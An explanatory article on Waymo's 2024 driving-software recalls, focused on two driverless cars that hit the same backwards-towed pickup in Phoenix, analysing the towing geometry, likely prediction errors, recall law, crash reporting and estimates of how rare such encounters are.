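# Waymo's 2024 software recalls after collisions with a towed pickup truck and a utility pole

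## How Waymo's cars choose a path and what a software recall is

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, twice recalled its driving software in 2024. The first recall, in February, came after two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The second, in June, came after another driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. Nobody was hurt in the three crashes. Each recall covered Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Waymo had already installed new software on every affected car by the time it filed the recall paperwork with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects and recalls.

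Waymo opened its driverless ride-hailing service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020. By late 2023, its cars there were electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs with the fifth generation of Waymo's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car without a human. Waymo (2020) designed that generation to fit several kinds of vehicle, for goods as well as passengers. The company owned the whole fleet and had never offered a car for sale. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 affected systems. By February 2024, the cars had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver and served over a million trips, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). Waymo (2026) has since introduced a sixth generation, but both recalls concern the fifth.

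### From sensors to steering

Suppose a Waymo car is driving in the right-hand lane of a wide Phoenix street, and a car ahead in the next lane begins to slow. Three pieces of software, which run in sequence and rely on a map, determine how the Waymo car responds. Waymo's *Safety Report* (2020) describes this arrangement. It was written when the company's ride-hailing fleet still consisted of Chrysler Pacifica minivans, but Waymo's 2021 accounts of the fifth-generation system name the same main parts.

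Before a trip begins, Waymo's mapping team has already driven the streets in test vehicles, recorded them with the vehicles' sensors and built a three-dimensional map of lane markers, kerbs, crosswalks and traffic lights. On the road, the ADS matches live sensor data against this map to locate the car. In the example, the map already shows that the street has two lanes in this direction and where the kerb runs. The map is legally and practically part of the driving system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) defines Waymo's system to include data as well as hardware and software, on or off the vehicle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the filing for the second recall, lists the map as a recalled component alongside the software.

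Perception is the part of the ADS that detects objects and estimates their type, position and motion. Radar measures the speed of the car ahead. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures its shape and distance out to about 300 metres, and cameras add colour and visual detail. *The Waymo Driver Handbook* (Waymo, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a truck approaches slow traffic on a freeway. At long range, the system detects the slowdown from camera and radar data and starts to brake. As the gap closes, it uses lidar data to refine its response. For the car in the next lane, perception produces something like a short record of a vehicle a certain distance ahead, heading parallel to the lane and slowing down.

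The prediction software uses that record to forecast where the other car will move over the next few seconds. It generates many possible paths based on the object's current speed and trajectory, its type (a cyclist moves differently from a car) and conditions such as a blocked lane. The slowing car might stop, turn left, or pull across into the Waymo car's lane to get around an obstruction. An ordinary car's heading is a good clue to its path, since a car under its own power goes roughly where its wheels point.

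The planner then chooses the Waymo car's own path and speed. Here it might slow down and leave a gap. Waymo's *Safety Report* describes a similar case, in which construction has closed the adjacent lane, the software predicts that a cyclist in that lane will move over, and the planner slows the car or makes room well in advance. The sequence repeats with new sensor data for as long as the car is moving.

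Each stage uses the output of the one before, so an error in one stage can cause errors in the next. If the forecast is wrong, the planner can choose a path that another vehicle will block, even if perception located that vehicle correctly. Waymo attributed the towed-truck collisions to prediction, while the conditions it listed for the pole crash involve perception and the map. The *Safety Report* also describes independent collision-avoidance systems that scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond to an object. Neither recall report mentions these systems, so it is unclear from the reports whether they acted.

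Waymo's driving software combines what people wrote or mapped with what models learned from data. *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021), a Waymo post, describes machine-learned models in every major part of the software, including planning. For example, the cars learned to drive a little slower up San Francisco's steep hills because residents do. A human team makes the map from raw material that sensors collect. Waymo also identifies the legal requirements of each place and builds them into the system, and its engineers deliberately added some defensive habits, such as staying out of other drivers' blind spots. The post doesn't specify how much of the planner is learned and how much is written by people, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular mistake came from a bad rule or from something a model learned wrongly from its data.

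### Requirements, examples and operating conditions

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, which engineers can use to design and test it. Waymo says its engineers analyse what could go wrong, derive safety requirements from that analysis and from federal and state law, and then test in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. For example, the second recall report refers to specifications for Waymo's map. Waymo meant to meet them near poles by including a "hard road edge", a mapped boundary of the drivable surface, between the pole and the part of the road where cars drive. Anyone with the map and the specification could check whether the map meets it at a given pole.

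Developers fit a learned component to a training dataset of examples instead of writing a rule for each thing it does. For a prediction model, one example might be a few seconds of recorded traffic together with what each vehicle did next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over a very large number of these examples until its forecasts come close to what happened. If slowing cars in the recordings often changed lanes, the model will tend to forecast lane changes for slowing cars, even though no engineer wrote that rule.

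The examples therefore play part of the role that a written specification plays in ordinary software. Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, said in a talk written up by Scale AI, a supplier of training data, that driving in Michigan in winter yields "super-useful data" for dealing with snow. The model still produces a forecast in a situation unlike anything in the dataset, but the forecast's quality depends on how well patterns from other situations apply, which nobody can determine by reading a document in advance.

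A requirement can apply to situations that are missing from the training data. "Do not hit the vehicle ahead" applies to every vehicle, including one that a tow truck is dragging backwards. If the dataset contains no such vehicle, as may happen, the component that has to meet the requirement has had little to learn from. Testing is supposed to expose these gaps. Waymo turns difficult encounters from the road into simulated scenarios, replays real drives with each new software release, and has published a list of the scenario types it tests. Waymo reported more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and over 20 billion in simulation by August 2021, but a sufficiently odd arrangement of vehicles can still be missing from all of them.

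The third term is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. For NHTSA, these include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Waymo defines its own ODD by geography, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. Its software will not plan a route outside the mapped area, and if conditions change suddenly, as in a snowstorm, the system should bring the car to a safe stop. An ODD defined this way is fairly coarse, because it can be used to decide whether a car should be on a given Phoenix street on a given evening but doesn't list what the car might encounter there.

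### Recalls and crash reports

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) states that US law treats an automated driving system, including its software, as "motor vehicle equipment". Waymo therefore has a manufacturer's duties for its driving system, even though Jaguar built the cars. A finding that a product fails a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect triggers those duties, even if nobody has been injured. Both 2024 recalls were for defects. The order also cites a 1977 appeals court ruling that the purpose of the law is to prevent serious injuries from established defects before they occur.

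A manufacturer that finds such a defect must file a report, known in the industry as a Part 573 report after the section of the federal regulations that governs it. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives the manufacturer five working days to file after either it or NHTSA determines that the defect is safety-related. Because the deadline runs from that determination, a manufacturer can file weeks after a crash and still comply.

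The report must identify the manufacturer and the affected products, and explain how those products differ from similar ones outside the recall. It must give the number of affected products and the estimated share that has the defect, describe the defect and the risk it poses, and list, in order, the events that led to the determination. It must also describe the remedy and the schedule for notifying owners. Some of this can come later, but the first filing must identify the manufacturer and the affected products and describe the defect.

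NHTSA checks recall reports for missing information. In *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter dated one day after Waymo's first filing, NHTSA demanded an amended report because Waymo had not properly identified the recalled component or explained how it had determined the scope of the recall.

In law, a recall is the notice of a defect plus a free remedy, which can be a software update that the manufacturer has already installed. Waymo explained that a recall normally tells owners about a repair their vehicle needs, whereas its first filing informed the public of an update that had begun in December 2023. Waymo had no outside owners to notify. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on cars that moved off too early from stopped school buses, also gave notice after the repair. The notice still has legal force, since a manufacturer that has told NHTSA of a defect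 may not sell the defective product or put it into interstate commerce until it has applied the remedy.

Waymo called the first recall voluntary, which is true in the limited sense that NHTSA had not ordered it, though Waymo filed after several conversations with the agency. But the regulation requires a company to report a safety defect once it has determined that its product has one, and Waymo wrote in the recall report that it was filing "to fulfill relevant notification obligations".

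Separately, the Standing General Order (SGO) has since 2021 required named companies to report to NHTSA crashes of vehicles with automated driving engaged, whether or not anyone suspects a defect. The version in force at all three Phoenix crashes defined a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, so hitting a pole counts as well as hitting a truck. A crash had to be reported only if the ADS was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over.

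The company had one calendar day to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, or if the crash involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car. It also had to send an update on the tenth day. It had five days to report a crash that led to a tow-away or set off an airbag. For all other crashes, the deadline was the fifteenth of the following month.

An SGO report is mostly a form. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the data the agency publishes include the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the car collided with and whether police investigated. The report also includes a narrative of what happened before, during and after the impact. NHTSA listed that narrative among the required contents in a consent order with Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, over Cruise's crash reporting.

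The company writes both documents. NHTSA publishes the crash data largely as companies submit them, and warns that early reports may be incomplete because companies must report before they have verified anything. Companies face penalties for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, up to $26,315 per violation per day under the 2023 order. They may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative. Outsiders would most want these fields after a crash like the ones in Phoenix. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, objected in 2026 that the order still allows companies to redact potentially critical details.

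NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025, removing the one-day deadline and the requirement to report some minor crashes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency decided to keep that version while it plans a permanent rule. Part 573 reports are public and tend to be more detailed, but manufacturers also choose what to write in them. In both of its 2024 reports, Waymo left the line for the cause of the defect at "NR" (not reported).

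## Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck, December 2023

On the morning of 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car with no riders was heading south on a Phoenix street at 35 mph in clear weather. It was in the left of two southbound lanes, next to a centre lane for left turns. A tow truck was driving south in the turn lane, going straight and pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards. The pickup sat at an angle, partly in the turn lane and partly in the Waymo car's lane. The Waymo car came up from behind, and its front left hit the pickup.

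The tow truck kept going after the first contact, which Waymo's timestamps put at 10:25. By the second, at 10:27, it was heading east on a street with the same layout, again going straight in the centre turn lane with the pickup sticking out into the lane on its right. Another Waymo car, also without riders, was approaching an intersection in that lane at 23 mph. Its front left hit the pickup too.

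Most of these details come from the SGO reports that Waymo sent to NHTSA, which an online tracker of robotaxi data reproduces. Waymo reported the later collision, at 10:27, first, in *Report 30270-6878* (2023), a five-day report filed in December because a vehicle had to be towed away. That report mentions that another Waymo car had already hit the same pickup. *Report 30270-7013* (2024), filed with the monthly batch in January, describes the 10:25 collision. Waymo marked both cars as within their operational design domain.

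NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each crash, and the street names in both narratives are blacked out, so the reports can be linked to 11 December only by what they describe. They describe two Waymo cars hitting one backwards pickup in Phoenix in the same month, which is hard to confuse with any other incident. NHTSA also gives each vehicle its own identifier, and the identifiers in the two reports differ, which confirms that two cars were involved.

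The collisions were milder than the speeds suggest, because those are the Waymo cars' speeds over the road and all the vehicles were moving in the same direction. Waymo wrote in its recall report that both contacts had "low relative speeds", but gave no figure. If the tow truck was going 30 mph at the first contact, for example, the Waymo car was gaining on it at 5 mph.

A low closing speed also suggests that each car had the pickup in view for some time. At 5 mph, a car needs about 13 seconds to close a gap of 30 metres. The ADS would have made many forecasts in that time, so the error probably kept recurring. However, the reports don't rule out that the cars arrived fast and braked late.

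### Where Waymo's accounts differ

In its narratives, Waymo gave both times as Pacific time. Phoenix, which stays on Mountain Standard Time all year, is an hour ahead of California in December. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the agency's guide to the data, defines the time field as local time, but Waymo entered 10:25 and 10:27 there too. Either the collisions happened at 11:25 and 11:27 in Phoenix and Waymo entered California time in the field, or the "PT" in the narratives is a mistake. The first seems likelier because Waymo is based in California. Both collisions happened in daylight in either case.

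The gap between the collisions is also uncertain. Waymo wrote "several minutes" in the recall report and in the second collision's SGO report, and "a few minutes" in its blog post, but its own timestamps are two minutes apart. These are rounded to the minute, so the true gap could be anywhere from just over one minute to just under three. The length matters because two minutes is hardly enough for a person to review the first contact and warn other cars nearby, whereas five or six might have been. The timestamps are probably better evidence than the written summaries, since NHTSA notes that automated vehicles tend to have relatively advanced data recording.

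In its blog post, Waymo reported "minor vehicle damage" for the two collisions together. In its SGO report on the second, Waymo wrote that "a vehicle involved was towed away as a result of the crash" but did not identify the vehicle. The Waymo car seems more likely, since the pickup was already being towed. Both statements can be true, because a driverless car with a damaged sensor may need a tow even when the repair is small. The blog post did not mention that a vehicle was towed away after the crash.

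In its blog post, Waymo wrote that the pickup was "improperly towed", at an angle across two lanes. In its recall report, Waymo instead used "improperly" to describe the tow truck driving straight ahead in a lane meant for turning. Both criticisms may be fair, but they come from one party to the collisions, and neither document includes the tow truck driver's account.

Gilboy (2024) wrote in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*, an article for the car website The Drive, that the tow truck "reportedly fled the scene". Waymo had written only that the tow truck did not pull over or stop after the first contact. The driver may not have noticed a light knock on the far end of the towed pickup. Waymo told the Phoenix police and the Arizona Department of Public Safety about both collisions that same day.

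### Why the pickup stayed at an angle

Waymo reported a narrow defect in its software, which might wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle "had a significant steer angle applied". The steer angle is the angle of the wheels relative to the vehicle's body. Waymo wrote that the turned wheels kept the towed vehicle at an angle to the tow truck, so that it persistently failed to track behind the truck.

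The pickup was being towed backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the back. Presumably the tow truck had lifted the pickup's rear wheels, while the front wheels rolled along the road, turned to one side.

There can be good reason to tow a pickup backwards. Ford's *2022 Wrecker Towing Guide* (2022) generally advises tow operators to keep the drive wheels off the ground, which for a rear-wheel-drive pickup means lifting the back. If the front wheels stay on the road, Ford tells operators to hold the steering wheel in place with an approved locking device rather than rely on the steering column lock. Toyota warns against towing a vehicle from the rear with the engine switch off, because the steering lock is too weak to keep the front wheels straight. In Phoenix, somebody may have skipped the locking device or fitted it with the wheels already turned, or the pickup's steering may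 have been broken. It is not clear from Waymo's reports which of these happened.

Geometry shows why turned wheels would produce the behaviour Waymo described. Suppose the tow truck drives straight ahead at speed v. The hitch angle θ is the angle between the tow truck's direction and the towed vehicle's. The steer angle is δ, and L is the distance from the hitch to the axle whose wheels roll on the road.

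A rolling wheel moves in the direction it points and does not slide sideways. *Planning for a Car Pulling 3 Trailers*, a worked example on the website of the roboticist Steven LaValle, relies on the same condition. The axle of the towed vehicle has two motions at once. The tow truck drags it forward at speed v, and it swings around the hitch at speed L·dθ/dt. The wheels point at an angle of θ+δ to the road, so the part of the forward motion that runs sideways across the wheels is v·sin(θ+δ). The matching part of the swing is L·cos δ·dθ/dt. If the wheels do not slide, these two parts must cancel, which gives

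L·cos δ·dθ/dt = −v·sin(θ+δ)

An ordinary trailer has fixed wheels, so δ = 0 and the formula becomes dθ/dt = −(v/L)·sin θ. This is the standard trailer model in robotics. It appears on *Car With Trailer*, a page by the robotics group IMRCLab, and the section *A car pulling trailers* in LaValle's 2006 textbook extends it to a chain of trailers. In this model, whenever the trailer is out of line, the angle moves back towards zero.

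Small angles decay exponentially, with a time constant of L/v. A full-size pickup might have an L of about 3.7 metres. At 10 metres per second (22 mph), close to the second Waymo car's speed, the time constant is 0.37 seconds. A trailer that starts 20° out of line is about 1.4° out after one second.

With its wheels turned by 20°, the towed vehicle stops swinging when θ+δ = 0, which means the hitch angle is 20° to the opposite side. The wheels then point straight down the road and roll freely, so nothing pulls the crooked body back into line. If a bump disturbs the vehicle, it returns to the same angle within a second or so. Its axle runs L·sin δ, or about 1.3 metres, to one side of the tow truck's path. The offset would be 0.6 metres with the wheels turned by 10° and nearly 1.9 metres with them turned by 30°.

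The turned wheels therefore explain both conditions in Waymo's description, the persistent angle and the failure to track behind. They also fit the facts of the two collisions. The formula for the offset does not include speed, so the pickup would have stuck out equally far at both contacts, even if the tow truck had slowed down in between. The tow truck must have turned to get from southbound to eastbound, most simply with one left turn, and the pickup was still sticking out to the right afterwards. An ordinary trailer that had swung wide in the turn would have been almost straight again within about ten metres.

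Waymo has not published the actual angle. 20° is only an example, but it is about the right size. Assuming lanes 3.6 metres wide, a tow truck in the middle of the turn lane, and a pickup 2 metres wide with 0.9 metres of bodywork beyond its front axle, the pickup's outermost corner reaches about 0.7 metres into the neighbouring lane at 20°. A Jaguar I-Pace is about 1.9 metres wide, so in the middle of that lane it has roughly 0.85 metres free on each side and would narrowly miss the pickup. At 25°, the corner reaches a little over a metre into the lane, and the front left of the car hits it.

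The model leaves out the slight slip of real tyres and the possibility that a towing attachment may not pivot freely. Neither would change the main result, that a vehicle with its rear wheels turned travels straight down the road while pointing at an angle to it.

### What the software may have predicted

Waymo has not disclosed which wrong motion its software predicted. In the blog post, Waymo attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. NHTSA wrote only that the system "may inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle". The towing model cannot show which prediction the software made, but it can help compare the possibilities. For the 20° example at 10 metres per second, the table shows the predicted position of the pickup's front axle one second later under four simple assumptions.

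| Assumption behind the forecast | Sideways movement after one second | Waymo car's lane in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The pickup follows like an ordinary trailer | 1.2 m to the left | Clear |
| The pickup moves along the line of its body, tail first | 3.4 m to the left | Clear |
| The pickup drives where its nose points | 3.4 m to the right, and back towards the Waymo car | Blocked by an oncoming vehicle |
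| The pickup's observed motion continues in a straight line | None | Still partly blocked |

In the model, the last row is the true answer. The pickup moves parallel to the road the whole time, so a forecast that just extended its observed motion would have been about right.

The software could easily mistake the pickup for an ordinary trailer, because nearly everything that vehicles tow does swing back into line. It would then forecast that the pickup was about to move in behind the tow truck, giving the planner little reason to slow down. A moment later the pickup would still be sticking out, and the software would make the same forecast again. In the model, an ordinary trailer in the pickup's position leaves the neighbouring lane in about a third of a second. A Waymo car gaining on the pickup at 5 mph closes the gap by about 75 centimetres in that time. A planner that relied entirely on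 the forecast and kept no safety margin could therefore get within a metre of the pickup before the software forecast a collision. Waymo's planner presumably keeps some margin, so this is the extreme case.

The second assumption would suit a vehicle under its own power. A car moving forward while angled 20° to the left of the road is usually changing lanes or turning. On that basis, the pickup would have been about to leave the Waymo car's lane and cross the turn lane. It could not have done so while attached to the tow truck, since moving 3.4 metres sideways would have carried it well past the tow truck's path. This explanation works only if the software treated the pickup as a separate vehicle, or at least ignored how the tow truck limited its movement.

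The third assumption is close to what some readers took from the news. The pickup's front faced the Waymo cars, as an oncoming vehicle's would. Gilboy wrote that the first car "misinterpreted the conjoined vehicles' direction of travel". That goes beyond Waymo's filing, in which the company discussed the pickup's future motion and did not state that the system had misread its current direction. This reading also fits the collisions less well. A car that forecast an oncoming vehicle in its own lane should have braked hard or steered away, but Waymo recorded the first car as proceeding straight at 35 mph. The system would also have had to discount its own radar and lidar measurements, which would have shown the pickup moving with the traffic.

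The software may also have mispredicted the pickup's speed. If it expected the pickup to pull ahead, the Waymo car could have hit it from behind even if the software had predicted its sideways position correctly. The phrase "incorrectly predicted the future motion" covers a speed error too. But then it is unclear why Waymo's description of the defect centers on a steer angle.

Of these candidates, the ordinary trailer seems to fit best. Waymo defined the defect by a towed vehicle that was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle", which would be natural wording if the software had predicted that the vehicle would track. This evidence is weak, because the wording also specifies which situations the recall covers, and a learned prediction model need not have followed any one of these rules. It may have given weight to several possible paths and too little to the one the pickup took.

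## The software fix and Waymo's first recall, December 2023 to February 2024

Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the two collisions and decided seven weeks later that the old software had a defect it had to report. Most of the dates come from the chronology in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024).

Waymo staff escalated both collisions to the company's "Field Safety process", an internal procedure that Waymo did not explain further. Waymo then prepared an "expedited" software update. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA on 15 December and again on 20 December, when it began installing the update. By 12 January 2024, every affected car had the new software.

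Waymo wrote that the update never interrupted its ride-hailing service, so cars with the old software presumably kept driving until they were updated, some for up to 32 days after the collisions. Waymo has not disclosed whether it took any precautions during those weeks, such as having the cars keep clear of tow trucks.

Waymo and NHTSA had three more discussions, on 17 January, 5 February and 7 February. Also on 7 February, 26 days after the last car received the fix, Waymo's Safety Board decided that the company should file a recall report. Waymo wrote the date of the decision as "2/7/2023" in the filing, which is plainly a slip for 2024 because it is ten months before the collisions.

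It's hard to tell from the public documents how much NHTSA influenced the decision. Waymo wrote that it had "carefully considered" the agency's points but did not say what they were. Its continued analysis had confirmed its view that the risk was low, yet it decided to file on the same day as its last discussion with the agency, which suggests that NHTSA's arguments mattered. Waymo gave the "unique characteristics" of the collisions as its reason but did not explain them. It probably meant that two of its cars had hit the same vehicle.

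### When Waymo filed

News reports give different filing dates. CDLLife's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same towed pickup* (2024) gives Wednesday, 14 February, and Reuters' *Waymo recalls 444 self-driving vehicles over software error* (2024) gives Thursday, 15 February. The public copy of the recall report carries the date 16 February.

The correct date for Waymo's report to NHTSA is Tuesday, 13 February. NHTSA gave that date in its acknowledgement letter of 14 February. Waymo also wrote in its blog post that it had filed "earlier today", and Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* (2024) dates the post to Tuesday. The copy of 16 February came after NHTSA's letter, in which the agency demanded an amended report. Reuters may have used the date the documents appeared on NHTSA's website, but that is a guess.

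The two-day difference has some legal importance. Waymo had five working days from the Safety Board's decision to file, so its deadline was 14 February. It filed one day early, but would have been one day late if Reuters' date were right.

### What the recall report leaves out

The recall, number 24E-013, covered 444 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Newsday described it as Waymo's first recall over a software concern. In the amended report, Waymo said it had found the affected systems from its records of which vehicles could drive without a human and which software each one had. It identified the recalled component as the fifth-generation software from before the 20 December release.

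In the report, Waymo described the situation in which the ADS might make a wrong prediction, but not why, and marked the cause as not reported. NHTSA did not ask for the cause when it demanded the amended report.

Waymo also gave little detail about the fix. In the part of the form for describing how the remedy differs from the recalled component, Waymo wrote that a new software release contained the remedy. Waymo's engineers might have added examples of crooked towed vehicles to the training data and retrained the prediction model. They might instead have written a special rule for towed vehicles that stay out of line, or made the planner leave more room around anything under tow.

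Waymo's choice among these affects which other situations the fix would cover. Extra room around towed vehicles would also help with a swaying trailer or a badly secured boat, whereas a rule for turned rear wheels might help only in cases nearly identical to the Phoenix pickup. Nine days seems short for retraining and validating a large model, so Waymo may have made a narrower change. But this is weak evidence, because Waymo could have generated examples in simulation.

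Waymo wrote in its blog post that it had rigorously tested the fix, but gave no results. In the recall report, it wrote that the update was meant to "mitigate" the issue, so it did not promise to prevent every such collision.

### How rare the situation was

Waymo called the situation "exceptionally rare" in the recall report and rated both collisions as low in severity. It published no rate or analysis to support the claim of rarity, but the distance the fleet had driven is public, so a rough check is possible.

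Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reported in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* that the fleet had driven 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles by the end of October 2023. By 13 February 2024, the total was over 10 million. If the miles built up steadily between those dates, the fleet had driven about 8.3 million by the time of the collisions with the pickup.

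The best simple estimate is one encounter of this kind per 8.3 million miles, since only one is known to have occurred in that distance. The two collisions count as one encounter because they involved the same badly towed pickup and the same tow truck. Counting them separately would double the estimated rate.

A single event leaves a great deal of uncertainty. The usual model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If λ is the number of encounters one would expect in the distance driven, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^−λ. The exact 95% interval runs between two values of λ:

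- At the upper limit, the chance of seeing one encounter or none is only 2.5%. Solving e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.57.
- At the lower limit, the chance of seeing at least one encounter is only 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^−λ = 0.025 gives λ = 0.025.

Dividing 8.3 million miles by these limits gives a range from one encounter per 1.5 million miles to one per 330 million.

The practical effect depends on how much the fleet drives. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By March 2026, Waymo reported over four million. The table applies the estimate to each period. The first row's weekly figure relies on the same steady-growth assumption as the 8.3 million.

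| Period | Miles per week | One encounter every | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to February 2024 | about 190,000 | 10 months | 8 weeks to 33 years |
| October 2025 | about 2 million | 4 weeks | 5 days to 3 years |
| March 2026 | over 4 million | 2 weeks | 3 days to 19 months |

The choice of mileage figure makes little difference compared with these ranges. At the 2025 rate of driving, the October 2023 total of 7.14 million miles gives an estimate of one encounter every three and a half weeks, and 10 million miles gives one every five weeks.

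So the situation could be fairly routine for the fleet even if it is exceptionally rare for one person. Waymo equates 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, which makes 8.3 million miles about nine lifetimes. Most people would never come up behind a pickup towed like this one, but on the central estimate, Waymo's cars would have done so about once a month by late 2025. Waymo later made a similar point in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), writing that its cars deal with "one in a million events" every week.

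Waymo kept its cars on the road while it installed the fix. If it updated them at a steady pace from 20 December to 12 January, cars with the old software drove roughly 560,000 more miles after the collisions. The chance of another encounter in that distance was about 6.5% on the central estimate and about 31% at the upper limit.

### Problems with the estimate

The main problem is that nobody would be doing this calculation if the cars had not hit the pickup. Many other odd situations, some just as likely, had not yet happened to a Waymo car by December 2023, and nobody was estimating their rates. Estimating a situation's rate because it has just occurred guarantees a count of at least one, which tends to make it look more common than it is.

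We can account for this bias by assuming that at least one encounter occurred. The probability of exactly one is then λ/(e^λ − 1), which is highest when λ is close to zero. The lower limit therefore disappears, and the data are compatible with a situation that the fleet might meet once in a billion miles. The upper limit falls only slightly, from 5.57 to about 5.4. Such encounters were therefore probably no more frequent than about one per 1.5 million miles, but the calculation can't show that they were as frequent as one per 8.3 million.

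Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving safety, gave an example in a NASA workshop talk that shows how large the bias could be. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, then a billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times, and with some luck engineers can fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal only 1% of them. Fixing those would improve the average from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

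In the second of Koopman's worlds, a fleet would meet about eight surprises in its first 8.3 million miles. Each would appear to occur once per 8.3 million miles, although its true rate would be about 12,000 times lower. Waymo might then be right that this way of towing a pickup was exceptionally rare, but that would not be very reassuring, because the next collision would come from some other exceptionally rare situation. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman objects to rarity as an excuse because, although each rare event is unlikely, there are so many kinds that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

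The calculation is also biased in the other direction, because it counts only encounters that ended in a crash. A Waymo car might have passed a crooked pickup safely because it was two lanes away, or have been following slowly enough to stop, and crash reports would not include those encounters. NHTSA reasoned similarly in 2025, after a news report of one Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Based on its contact with Waymo and the fleet's mileage, the agency judged that similar earlier incidents were likely.

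Another problem with pooling all of the fleet's miles is that different software versions drove them. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned that every software update potentially invalidates previous experience. How often a car meets a badly towed pickup depends on tow operators, but whether it hits the pickup depends on the software, and earlier versions may have handled the pickup better or worse.

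If the central estimate held in every city, Waymo's cars would have met about 32 more towed vehicles that stay out of line with their tow trucks between the collisions and the end of June 2026, with a range from roughly one to 176. Waymo could narrow that range considerably by searching its driving logs for such vehicles. It may have done so for its 2024 analysis, but does not appear to have published a count.

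Waymo's claim of low harm has better support, at least for the two collisions, which happened at low relative speed and injured no one. They are limited evidence about the defect in general. The same tow truck was pulling the same pickup both times, so the second mild collision adds little to the first. Waymo's description of the defect also includes no limit on speed. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the closing speed, so a car that closed on the pickup at 20 mph would hit it with 16 times the energy of one closing at 5 mph. Koopman makes the general point that "getting lucky doesn't scale", so a potentially severe event remains a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt.

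### Why the second collision matters

Gilboy attributed the second collision to "cosmic comic timing". It was bad luck that another Waymo car came up behind the tow truck so soon, but once it had, a second collision was not much of a coincidence.

For comparison, Waymo's cars had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to Kusano and colleagues. At the fleet's 190,000 miles a week, that is one crash every two and a half weeks. If these crashes happened independently, the chance of another in the three minutes after any given crash would be about 1 in 8,000.

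The two Phoenix collisions had two things in common, the pickup and the software. The pickup was a hazard to everyone in the lane, so human drivers might also have hit it one after another. But human drivers differ. One may be looking at a phone while the next is alert, and even a driver who has never seen a vehicle towed like this can notice something is wrong and hang back. The Waymo cars had the same defect, as the recall report's estimate of 100% implies. Engineers call this a common cause of failure, meaning one fault that makes several units fail together, so that having more units provides no protection.

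Suppose each driver who comes up behind the pickup has a 10% chance of hitting it. If two drivers' errors are independent, the chance that both hit it is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose two cars run the same software, and there is a 10% chance that the software can't handle the pickup at all. The chance that both cars hit it is then 10%. The average number of collisions is the same in both cases, but with shared software, once the first car has hit the pickup, the second is almost certain to hit it too.

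Real cars fall between these extremes, because their speed and position also affect what happens. In Phoenix, the cars approached at different speeds on different streets and still hit the pickup in the same way, which suggests that the error did not depend on small details of the approach. Waymo has not disclosed whether any of its other cars met the pickup that morning and avoided it.

Nothing public shows that the second car received information about the first collision. In the recall report, Waymo described the escalation to its Field Safety process only after describing both collisions, and it did not mention a warning to other cars in either the report or the blog post. Waymo may have sent one without mentioning it, but it had little time, and the warning would have had to account for a hazard that was moving.

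Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct the whole fleet at once. When a human driver hits a badly towed pickup, at best that one driver learns from it. Waymo's engineers studied two collisions and changed the software on 444 systems, including those in cars that had never been near the tow truck. If the fix worked, no Waymo car should make the same mistake again. This advantage over human drivers grows with the size of the fleet.

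Every car had the defect from the start, but the fix took nine days to begin and 32 to finish. A fix installed across the fleet can also fail in every car. Koopman notes that retraining on a troublesome situation does not always cure it, and Waymo's later school-bus recall may be an example. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents in that case happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy.

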